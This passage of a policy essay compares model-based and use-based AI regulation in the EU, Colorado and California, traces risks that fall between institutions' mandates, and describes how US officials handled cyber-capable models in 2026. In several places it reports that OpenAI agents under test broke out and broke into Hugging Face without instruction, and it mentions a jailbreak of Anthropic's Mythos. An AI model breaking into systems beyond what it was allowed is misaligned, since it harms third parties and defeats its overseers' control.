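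The model-based part of the Act puts duties on the AI developer instead, and none on the supermarket. The developer must give the software firm some documentation about the model. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess large-scale dangers, and most do this by following a code of practice. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) covers models and "not AI systems" such as the hiring tool. The developer's staff would test whether the model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network, and they might never ask it to rank a job application. But only the developer can retrain the model, which might repair every hiring tool built on it.

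In July 2026, an amendment made it easier for developers to look for bias in a model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, lets them use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. The article that allows this also says that it "does not create any obligation" to do so. Checking for bias will therefore remain optional for the developer, even after the high-risk duties apply and the software firm has to do it.

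The regulator can also depend on who owns the tool. The EU AI Office would generally supervise the hiring tool if the AI developer had built and sold it itself, but because an unrelated firm built it, a national authority supervises it instead.

### How the EU came to have both designs

The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, sorted AI almost entirely by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed detailed duties on high-risk uses, including hiring and credit. Chatbots would have had to identify themselves as machines, and most other systems would have faced no new duties.

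These tiers suited products with one purpose. A general-purpose model can write poems, rank job applicants and debug software, so it had no obvious tier. Its developer could therefore leave the duties to the businesses that built products on it. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this gap hard to ignore. EU lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models before they agreed on the final text in December 2023.

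The chapter has two levels, and lawmakers and officials used training compute to set the threshold for each. Under Commission guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. All developers of such models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

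The size threshold creates only a presumption about whether a model is dangerous, so it mainly determines who has to argue the point. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens fell somewhat below the threshold. If its developer doubled the training text, the total would be

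$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25},$$

and the presumption would apply. The supermarket's applicants might fare equally badly with either model, because the number of operations says nothing about how a model treats foreign names.

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety chapter of the Code of Practice in nine months, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer works out how each could cause harm, estimates the likelihood and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,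 explains. Three of the four risks were already standard categories in developers' own frameworks. OpenAI had dropped the fourth, manipulation, from its framework three months before the Code came out.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, as *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, pointed out. The optional list also included risks to the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. The campaign group CAIDP, which took part in the drafting, complained that the Code was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

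The drafters seem to have relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, discrimination isn't specific to those models, because a mediocre model can discriminate as badly as an excellent one, though it is much less likely to help anyone build a weapon.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) makes two arguments against this reading. The first is that the Act's own preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international bodies had identified. This is a good argument, since lawmakers had little reason to mention bias there if they thought it irrelevant to these models. The second is that the draft made the EU an outlier, because the International AI Safety Report of 2025 lists privacy and environmental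 harms as systemic risks. This argument is weaker, because "systemic" has different meanings in the report and the Act.

Lobbying may have played a part. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* notes that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous draft, so the drafters had a reason to shorten the compulsory list. But this doesn't explain why they cut discrimination in particular, since developers had had tests for bias for years, and tests for weapons or loss of control are probably harder to run. The AI platform Hugging Face, in its *EU AI Act* (2025), objected to two of the risk categories kept in the third draft, calling them among the "most problematic".

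The final Code, published in July 2025, was somewhat broader than the third draft. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. When enforcement began a year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks. A developer must therefore address mass discrimination if it identifies this as a systemic risk of its model, but it must assess cyber offence whether or not it believes the risk exists.

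In March 2025 there was a reasonable case for this arrangement. The Act's high-risk rules were due to cover discrimination in hiring and lending from August 2026, so the Code could concentrate on dangers that a list of uses would miss. The British government had made a similar argument before the Bletchley summit, when it left bias to other forums. But such a division depends on the other rules taking effect on time.

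### Why did lawmakers delay only one part?

The Omnibus delayed the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date became 2 August 2028. Lawmakers left the list of high-risk uses unchanged, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. For 16 months after the original date, the software firm in the example would have no duty under the AI Act to check its hiring tool for bias, although older laws on equality and data protection still applied.

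The AI Office meanwhile gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

#### Missing standards

The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Without a standard, each software firm has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate check for bias, and a regulator may later disagree.

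The use-based design partly caused the delays. High-risk rules need standards for many kinds of product, authorities in 27 countries and independent bodies to certify some of the systems. The rules on models needed one code and one office in Brussels. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus, in November 2025, made the delay depend on whether standards were ready, and it didn't directly affect the powers over models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. This fits the official explanation well. The final version has fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

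But EU lawmakers didn't always wait for guidance. The same Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, while the Commission's guidelines were still a draft open for comment until January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on models. Lawmakers didn't wait partly because a ban on one kind of product is much simpler than a set of duties for every employer and bank, but they also evidently accepted some legal uncertainty when they thought a harm was urgent enough.

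#### Lobbying

Companies had asked for delays to both parts of the Act. In 2025 about fifty of them called for the EU to "stop the clock", but the duties for model developers began that August, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*. If lobbying power alone had decided which parts were delayed, the large AI developers should have won a delay too.

The high-risk rules affect many more companies, though, including a good number of European manufacturers, banks and employers whose governments help write EU law. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes an exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The Omnibus gives a different reason, that machinery makers would otherwise face two overlapping sets of rules. These explanations could both be true, but lobbying probably explains this exemption better than it explains the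 general delay, which also covered uses with no powerful industry behind them, such as border control.

#### Framing

EU lawmakers added a ban on fake sexual images, which they would have had little reason to do if they had simply come to see catastrophic risk as more important than present harms. The ban targets a use of AI, and such images already have many victims. It fits Deborah Stone's account of causal stories, since someone who makes such an image usually intends the harm. But it also covers providers who fail to take reasonable precautions, so intent can't be the whole explanation.

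How the AI Office has used its powers is better evidence of framing. Just before those powers took effect, MLex's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office would probably start with safety and security. In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered the security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. As Mondaq describes them, neither set of requests dealt with discrimination.

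The office's staff are also better prepared for some risks than for others. The office employed more than 140 people in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity" (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan puts the number in the unit that evaluates models at 36. Many of the national authorities that would examine hiring tools were not set up on time.

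The danger may explain the office's priorities as well as the legal classification does. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the office's requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A regulator would probably have asked about security that August under any classification. The requests about training data also show that a regulator that sorts AI by model need not limit itself to catastrophes.

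Late standards explain most of the delay, and the law's design is much of the reason they were late. Because the Code's drafters left discrimination to the high-risk rules, this administrative delay also created a gap in protection. If they had kept discrimination on the Code's compulsory list, the AI Office could have asked developers about it in August 2026.

### How Colorado changed its mind

Colorado passed a use-based law in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit followed, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed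 a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 law never took effect.

The replacement still covers hiring, but removes the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the requirement for impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary written before the House made its last changes, sets out what the supermarket would have to do if it were in Colorado:

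1. Tell applicants that it is using an automated tool.
2. Explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of rejecting someone.
3. Let that person see and correct the personal data that the tool used.
4. Offer a meaningful review by a human.

The software firm would have to explain the tool's intended uses and known limitations to the supermarket. The attorney general can enforce these duties, but usually has to give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. Rejected applicants get no new right to sue, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act sets out how courts should divide the fault between the software firm and the supermarket.

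A rejected applicant can now ask for an explanation, but nobody has a specific duty to look for a pattern across thousands of applicants. A person who sees only their own rejection is unlikely to discover that the tool marks down foreign names. The federal government had made a similar change in 2025, when it kept appeals against its own algorithms but dropped the duty to look for discrimination. Use-based laws can therefore keep hiring as a category but no longer specifically require anyone to look for discrimination, the harm that first led to its inclusion.

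Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to fears of overregulation, and presents the EU's delay and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws as signs of the same mood. The EU deal can't have directly inspired the Colorado bill, because negotiators reached it on 7 May, the day the bill passed the Colorado Senate, though the Commission had proposed the delay the previous November. Industry criticism, the lawsuit and federal pressure explain Colorado's retreat better than missing standards, which were the main reason in Brussels. Most legislators accepted the lighter law, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

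Colorado's replacement for its AI Act should take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### States that regulate developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sorts AI by model. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must address catastrophic risks, defined as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear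 weapons, commits a cyber-attack or similar crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 also place their duties on developers.

| Law | Who is answerable | For what | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers | Failing to prevent harm to health, safety and rights, including bias | Software firm and supermarket, from December 2027 |
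| EU, models with systemic risk | Developers | Failing to assess and reduce large-scale risks | Developer, if it identifies mass discrimination as a systemic risk |
| Colorado, 2024 | Developers and deployers | Failing to take care to prevent discrimination | Nobody, because the law never took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 | Developers and deployers | Failing to inform, explain, correct or review | Software firm and supermarket, from January 2027 |
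| California, SB 53 | Large developers | Failing to publish and follow a safety plan, or to report incidents | Nobody |

"Nobody" in the last row applies only to SB 53. California's civil rights regulator has separate rules on automated hiring tools, and Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover discrimination by AI in employment. A state can protect job applicants with one law and regulate frontier developers with another, so a developer-based law does not show that the state ignores present harms.

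California's SB 53 and Colorado's new law are designed differently, but both mostly require companies to disclose things. Colorado's employers have to explain a decision to the person they rejected, while California's developers have to explain their precautions to the public and the state. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable level of discrimination or danger. A law that covers a few rich developers creates fewer opponents than one that covers every employer and landlord, which may be why California's law took effect and Colorado's original law did not.

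### The case for each design

The best argument for a use-based law is that most harm depends on context. A model that favours English-sounding names does little damage when it writes a short story and a great deal when it ranks job applicants. Employers can see whom they hire, so they can measure the model's effect without understanding how it works. A use-based law can also cover crude software. Colorado's definition includes any technology that processes personal data and computes an output to help decide something about an individual, so a company can't avoid the law by using a simple scoring formula and saying it isn't AI.

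A law that sorts AI by use works badly against people who will never comply, such as terrorists, who won't register a weapons project as a high-risk use. It also takes effect too late to prevent some accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were being tested and no customer was using them. Only the developer could have prevented the attack, which is the best argument for regulating models directly. Regulating models is also more efficient, because one developer can fix a fault that ten thousand employers would otherwise have to discover separately.

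The usual objection to model-based laws is that their thresholds go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, for instance, a model that took $10^{25}$ operations at first would take only

$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^3} = 1.25 \times 10^{24}$$

three years later. An equally dangerous model would then fall well below the EU's threshold. The training total also misses improvements made after training. At the same time, cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above the threshold, so officials may spend time on harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

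The EU's threshold can still work despite some of these problems because the Commission can change the number and designate smaller models individually. Doing so requires staff who can recognise a dangerous model without relying on the threshold. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the AI safety unit in 2026.

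Lists of uses go out of date as well. The 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose models, and the final Act had no specific ban on "nudification" apps until lawmakers added one in 2026. Updating that list took a new EU law, whereas the Commission can adjust the compute threshold through a quicker procedure. Colorado's broad definition should stay current longer than either, but it only covers decisions about individuals, so it would not apply to a model that breaks into a computer network.

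## Which risks fall between institutions' mandates?

An *orphaned risk* is a recognised danger that no institution is equipped to deal with. A danger is recognised if it appears in official or scholarly documents. An institution is equipped to deal with it if it has a mandate to do so, a budget and a way to measure the harm. A risk is still orphaned if several institutions each have one of these but none has all three.

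A risk can fall between institutions' mandates in three ways. Nobody may ever have assigned it. One body may have passed it to another that didn't take it up. This happened for a while in Europe, when the EU's code for AI models left discrimination to rules that lawmakers then postponed. Or governments may have split the risk among several bodies, so that none is responsible for all of it.

### Gaps in the lists

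Comparing lists of risks is the quickest way to find risks that may fall between institutions' mandates. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* draws on policies from the EU, the United States, China and nine AI developers. It sorts 314 risk categories from those policies into 45 broader groups.

One of these groups, "disempowering workers", appears in none of the company policies. It covers undermining workers' rights, making jobs worse, excessive surveillance and harmful disruption of the labour force. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, is the only government document in the sample that names it. Two other groups each appear in only one company's policy: non-consensual nudity (Stability AI, which makes image generators) and discouraging people from voting (OpenAI).

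A gap in this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company documents are mostly rules for customers. An AI developer can forbid its customers to make fake nudes, but it is very unlikely to forbid them to save on wages, so a usage policy is a poor place to look for protection of workers. The researchers also left out frontier safety frameworks, where developers cover biological and cyber risks in most detail. They warn that a longer list of categories isn't always better. Some categories in Chinese rules, such as "undermining national unity", amount to censorship.

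Recognizing a risk also doesn't create a duty to address it. The EU's data-protection law and AI Act mention 23 of the 45 groups if their non-binding preambles count, but the AI Act's binding requirements cover only seven. Gaps can close, as happened with fake nudes. Only one company policy in the sample named them in 2024, and in December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make them.

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the AI risks identified by American state governments with those identified by researchers. They ran up to 64 searches for each of the 50 states and found 31 with a committee on AI, 18 of which had published a report. Counting even single mentions, they then matched every risk in those reports to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories.

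| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyber-attacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 41% | 16% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| AI that works worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

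With 18 reports, 5 per cent means one report and 16 per cent means three. (The text of the paper gives 13 per cent for cyber-attacks and weapons, which no whole number of reports would produce.)

The states' priorities are nearly the reverse of those of the national testing institutes, which concentrate on weapons and hacking and mostly do not address bias. A risk missing from one list may therefore appear on another, and a state committee has good reasons to leave bioweapons to the federal government. The states' omission of loss of control is harder to justify this way, because the American centre's list of "demonstrable risks" also omitted it.

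The comparison is lopsided, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The repository draws on documents chosen because they classify AI risks, while some of the state reports are five pages long and mostly about using AI in government. Migineishvili and colleagues also treat the repository as a guide to research on human–computer interaction, although it covers a much wider field. Their statistical cut-off was lenient enough that some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the gap between 48 per cent and zero is probably real.

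The committees rarely assigned responsibility for even the risks they named. Many of their recommendations were for more study, more data or another committee. Connecticut's working group proposed a permanent advisory committee, and Vermont's task force advised against new state regulation for the time being. The mix of outside participants may have influenced what the committees discussed. Of the 35 who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

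### Bias, misinformation and automation in Britain

Britain is a better test of which risks fall between mandates than any list, because ministers said who would handle the risks left out of the Bletchley summit. Before the summit, officials assigned misinformation, bias and mass automation to international bodies and to "wider work across government", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). By late 2026, the outcomes for the three risks were very different.

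| Issue | Who worked on it | Money or staff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A grant programme and a responsible-technology unit, both since closed | Just over £465,000 in grants; about 33 staff | Four projects and a report |
| Misinformation | The National Security Online Information Team | Civil servants, in numbers that vary with the threat | Analysis of online trends for ministers |
| Automation | The AI Economics Institute, from June 2026 | Civil servants and outside economists | Research on jobs, firms and incomes |

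#### Bias

When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, removed bias from the AI Security Institute's remit in February 2025, he named two other government efforts to cover it. He told MPs that his department was supporting work on bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and that its work on *AI assurance* (methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy) would help the economy adopt AI responsibly.

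The challenge ended the next month. It had funded four projects since 2023, and its whole budget was about 0.7 per cent of what the AI Security Institute received in 2025/26 alone. The results, in the UK government's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), are good value for money. All four teams found some bias in the systems they examined.

One team, led by the company Coefficient Systems, asked large language models to rank CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicant's name. They repeated this 200 times for each job and each model. The models showed racial and gender bias, but the direction depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources post, and Asian candidates and men for a senior software engineering post. A test that only checked whether a model preferred white applicants would have missed this. No government body runs such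 tests on every new model, and the reason can't be the lack of a method, because Coefficient published its own as a free tool.

Researchers at King's College London checked a system that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital wards against more than 10,000 patient records. Its predictions were worse for people with short records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Women were also underrepresented in the data on cardiac arrests. After the team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, clinicians agreed with it in about 90 per cent of test cases.

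AI assurance, the second area Kyle named as covering bias, was already being reorganised. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which began in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had been responsible for it. In January 2025, a month before Kyle's statement, the unit announced on its blog that other teams would absorb its work (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025)).

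MPs later tried to find out where the old unit's work had gone. On 20 October 2025 the minister Ian Murray told one MP that work on the public sector's use of AI and on algorithmic transparency had joined the Government Digital Service, and that assurance had gone to the AI Opportunities Unit. His answer appears in *Innovation* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The next day Murray said there was "no direct equivalence" between the old unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). Both answers could be true if the Government Digital Service took the staff and changed their work, but an MP would struggle to tell from the answers who was responsible for bias.

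Responsibilities moved again when Burnham broke up the department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office took on public-sector AI adoption and assigned the Government Digital Service to the culture department and the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the housing ministry. Its fact sheet mentions neither AI bias nor AI assurance. Two weeks later, the Commons science committee complained that it was still unclear where the department's civil servants would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

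In Britain, discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it, and the equality and data-protection regulators, which both supported the challenge, still cover some AI bias. But they deal mainly with the organisations that use an AI system. Responsibility for bias in the underlying models was first passed to another body and then divided.

#### Misinformation

The government renamed its Counter Disinformation Unit the National Security Online Information Team in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit and 16 months before the AI Safety Institute made a similar change. The new name was meant to reflect a revised remit, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025). The team analyses publicly available material for threats to national security and public safety. In the same source, a minister said its subjects include foreign states,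 elections, and the use of AI and deepfakes.

A government team therefore remained responsible for misinformation, but treated it mainly as a security problem. When asked how many people worked in the team, the department replied that its size depended on the threat at the time (Parallel Parliament). That may be sensible for a unit that watches hostile states, but it makes the budget test hard for outsiders to apply.

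The team wouldn't notice a man who throws away his blood-pressure tablets because a chatbot told him to. His conversation is private, no foreign state is involved, and the team says it monitors trends, not individuals. His case would fall to the culture department.

#### Automation

Automation went the longest without a dedicated institution but ended up with the strongest one. In January 2025 a research programme led by the economist Christopher Pissarides recommended a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). Ministers launched a similar unit a year later. *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) describes a unit with a panel of advisers from business and trade unions, including the general secretary of Prospect.

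In its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published with the launch, the UK government admitted that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. Officials had said more than two years earlier that other parts of government were handling the subject.

In June 2026 the unit became part of a new AI Economics Institute, run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute studies how AI affects productivity, labour markets, firms and the distribution of income, and models AI's effects on the whole economy. Nobel laureate Simon Johnson chairs it. More than 30 large companies agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, which should help with the measurement problem (UK government, *Government to partner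 with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*).

The technology department, one of the institute's two parent departments, disappeared six weeks later. The Treasury remains, and a powerful ministry can protect the institute better than a grant programme could. The Treasury link may also help to explain why automation did better than bias, since lost jobs mean lost tax revenue. John Kingdon's account of policy windows fits too, because the Pissarides programme had a detailed proposal ready a year before ministers wanted one. Both explanations could hold even if officials did not judge automation the greater harm.

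### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people rely on a chatbot for company or comfort so heavily that it damages their lives. For several years, nobody had assigned responsibility for this risk. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team mentioned addiction only as a problem for others in the company to handle. The harm involves no attacker, so it is not misuse. It also affects people one at a time, so it would not meet a severity threshold of thousands of deaths. A content moderator who checks single messages could find nothing wrong with any of them.

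Government bodies began to take responsibility for the risks chatbots pose to users after families went to court. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, the following month. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

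The deaths were what political scientists call a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that draws official attention to a problem. They also changed the problem's category, from a vague worry about lonely people to a question of child safety and product liability, for which there were already regulators, lawyers and sympathetic legislators. But these groups mostly dealt with the acute harms. A company can write a rule for messages about suicide, while it is much harder to say when an adult who talks to a chatbot every evening, and sees a little less of his friends each month, has been harmed.

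### Models that nobody has released

AI developers use new models internally before they sell them, for instance to write code or run experiments. Most oversight focuses on release, including the national institutes' tests and the voluntary access under Trump's 2026 order. Duties under the EU's AI Act generally apply to models placed on the market. A model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in July 2026.

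While it was in force, for a little over a year, Biden's executive order partly covered the internal use of AI models in the United States, because its reporting duty applied whether or not a developer meant to release the model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state a summary. The developers still do the assessments themselves, and state officials may never have seen the models involved. The British institute has staff who can test for loss of control, but it depends on an invitation. Each body has something the others lack: the developers have the models, California has the law, and the institute has independent testers.

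This may be the easiest gap to close, because all the parts exist. A government would have to give testers the right to examine a model once its developer starts relying on it. Developers would object to letting outsiders into their most secret work, and any scheme would need a sensible definition of "relying on", since engineers constantly try out unfinished models.

### Slow loss of influence

Suppose a city council starts using AI to summarise residents' letters, then to draft replies, then to propose the budget. Councillors can overrule it at every stage, but after ten years few of them understand the budget well enough to do so. No model has acted against instructions or escaped, and each step may have saved money and improved the service. Some researchers fear the same thing could happen to whole economies and governments, and they call it *gradual disempowerment*.

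The loss of human agency is a recognized risk that few institutions cover. A third of the documents in the AI Risk Repository mention it, but only one of the 18 state reports does. The criteria in developers' frameworks tend to exclude it because it happens gradually and tests of a model reveal little about it. A model that performed perfectly in every test would, if anything, speed up the loss of agency.

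In Britain, the AI Security Institute works on the resilience of society, and the AI Economics Institute can track the distribution of income, which matters here because people who earn nothing from their work have less bargaining power. Neither is responsible for measuring how often a council, court or ministry still changes a decision because a person objected. An auditor could record each year how often officials overrule an AI system's advice and whether they were right to. A falling rate might only mean that the advice had improved, so the auditor would also have to insert some bad advice and see which officials notice it.

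### The case for narrow mandates

Institutions arguably have to leave most of these gaps to be competent at their own work. An institute responsible for all 314 categories would handle few of them well. A virologist, for example, would contribute little to a panel on fairness. The AI Security Institute's reputation rests largely on its specialists in a handful of subjects, and readers know what they can rely on its reports for.

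The government's handling of automation supports the argument that two narrow institutes that talk to each other are probably better than one that does everything. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government to speed up the AI Security Institute's research on the labour market. The minister pointed to the Future of Work Unit, which the institute supports, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026). The government then set up a separate AI Economics Institute, which deliberately copies the security institute's model of bringing in outside specialists who can move quickly (UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*).

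Not every risk that falls outside existing mandates needs its own agency. The state reports never mention the welfare of AI systems or the dangers of many AI systems interacting, but only 3 per cent of the research documents mention either. A government could reasonably wait for better evidence on these risks, or fund only a little research. General law covers some of the other risks, and reorganising departments is disruptive. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, warned that breaking up the technology department would cause uncertainty and loss of focus just after it had recovered from earlier changes.

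But the argument only works if the other body exists. In February 2025, Kyle had good reasons to keep his security institute out of disputes about bias, and he named a programme that dealt with it, but that programme had only about five weeks left to run. Before a minister narrows a mandate, Parliament could ask who will take on the excluded risk, for how long, with how much money, and what they will measure. Answering these questions in Kyle's case would have taken little time.

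## How did governments classify the cyber-capable models and agent break-ins of 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Claude Mythos model because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Mythos fitted the category of cyber misuse, which already had agencies, tests and laws. The break-in had the effects of a cyber-attack but resulted from a loss of control, and American officials mostly classified it as a security matter. In October they defined loss of control separately, but the definition came with no new budget or federal law.

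### Which offices took up Mythos?

Anthropic itself presented Mythos as a cyber danger. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave selected defenders early access so they could get ahead of attackers (Hersman 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

The American offices that responded mostly dealt with cybersecurity already. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the national cyber director's office sent large technology companies questions about AI and cyber defence, and that some companies hesitated to share sensitive information. On 5 May the testing centre then called CAISI announced agreements to examine unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

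TechTarget called the agreements a policy shift for an administration that had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI. But the tests would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Although Mythos brought more companies into testing, the tests still focused on these three "demonstrable risks", which Howard Lutnick had listed a year earlier.

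President Trump's executive order of 2 June then narrowed the government's attention to cyber. He had rejected a stronger version on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of measuring models' cyber abilities. In a letter published by his office (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside those agencies and publish its research. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that by August officials had finished the voluntary testing scheme on time, but had not said what it contained or when companies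 would start using it.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from Mythos 5 and a more heavily safeguarded version called Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. Commerce let some trusted partners back in on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They added that OpenAI had limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration.

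Commerce never publicly explained its June security concern. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Export controls suit that kind of problem because they restrict who may receive a technology, on the assumption that the danger lies in the recipient.

Most of the people who made the decisions do not test models. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos: the national cyber director, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the official in charge of export controls and three White House aides. None came from CAISI, although it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to restore access. Congress was also outside the process, and the five senators had to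 ask which agencies were responsible for judging a model's risk.

In mid-July, Hersman warned that the response to Mythos had produced structures tailored to cyber threats that would not suit the next danger, which she expected to be biological. Cyber-attacks are common and fairly predictable, and companies and agencies already have ways to share information about them, whereas biological attacks are rare and no equivalent channels exist. Her criticism of the narrow response was sound, but she was still preparing for misuse by hostile states and other "malign actors", and the next incident to alarm Washington did not involve one.

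### One break-in, several labels

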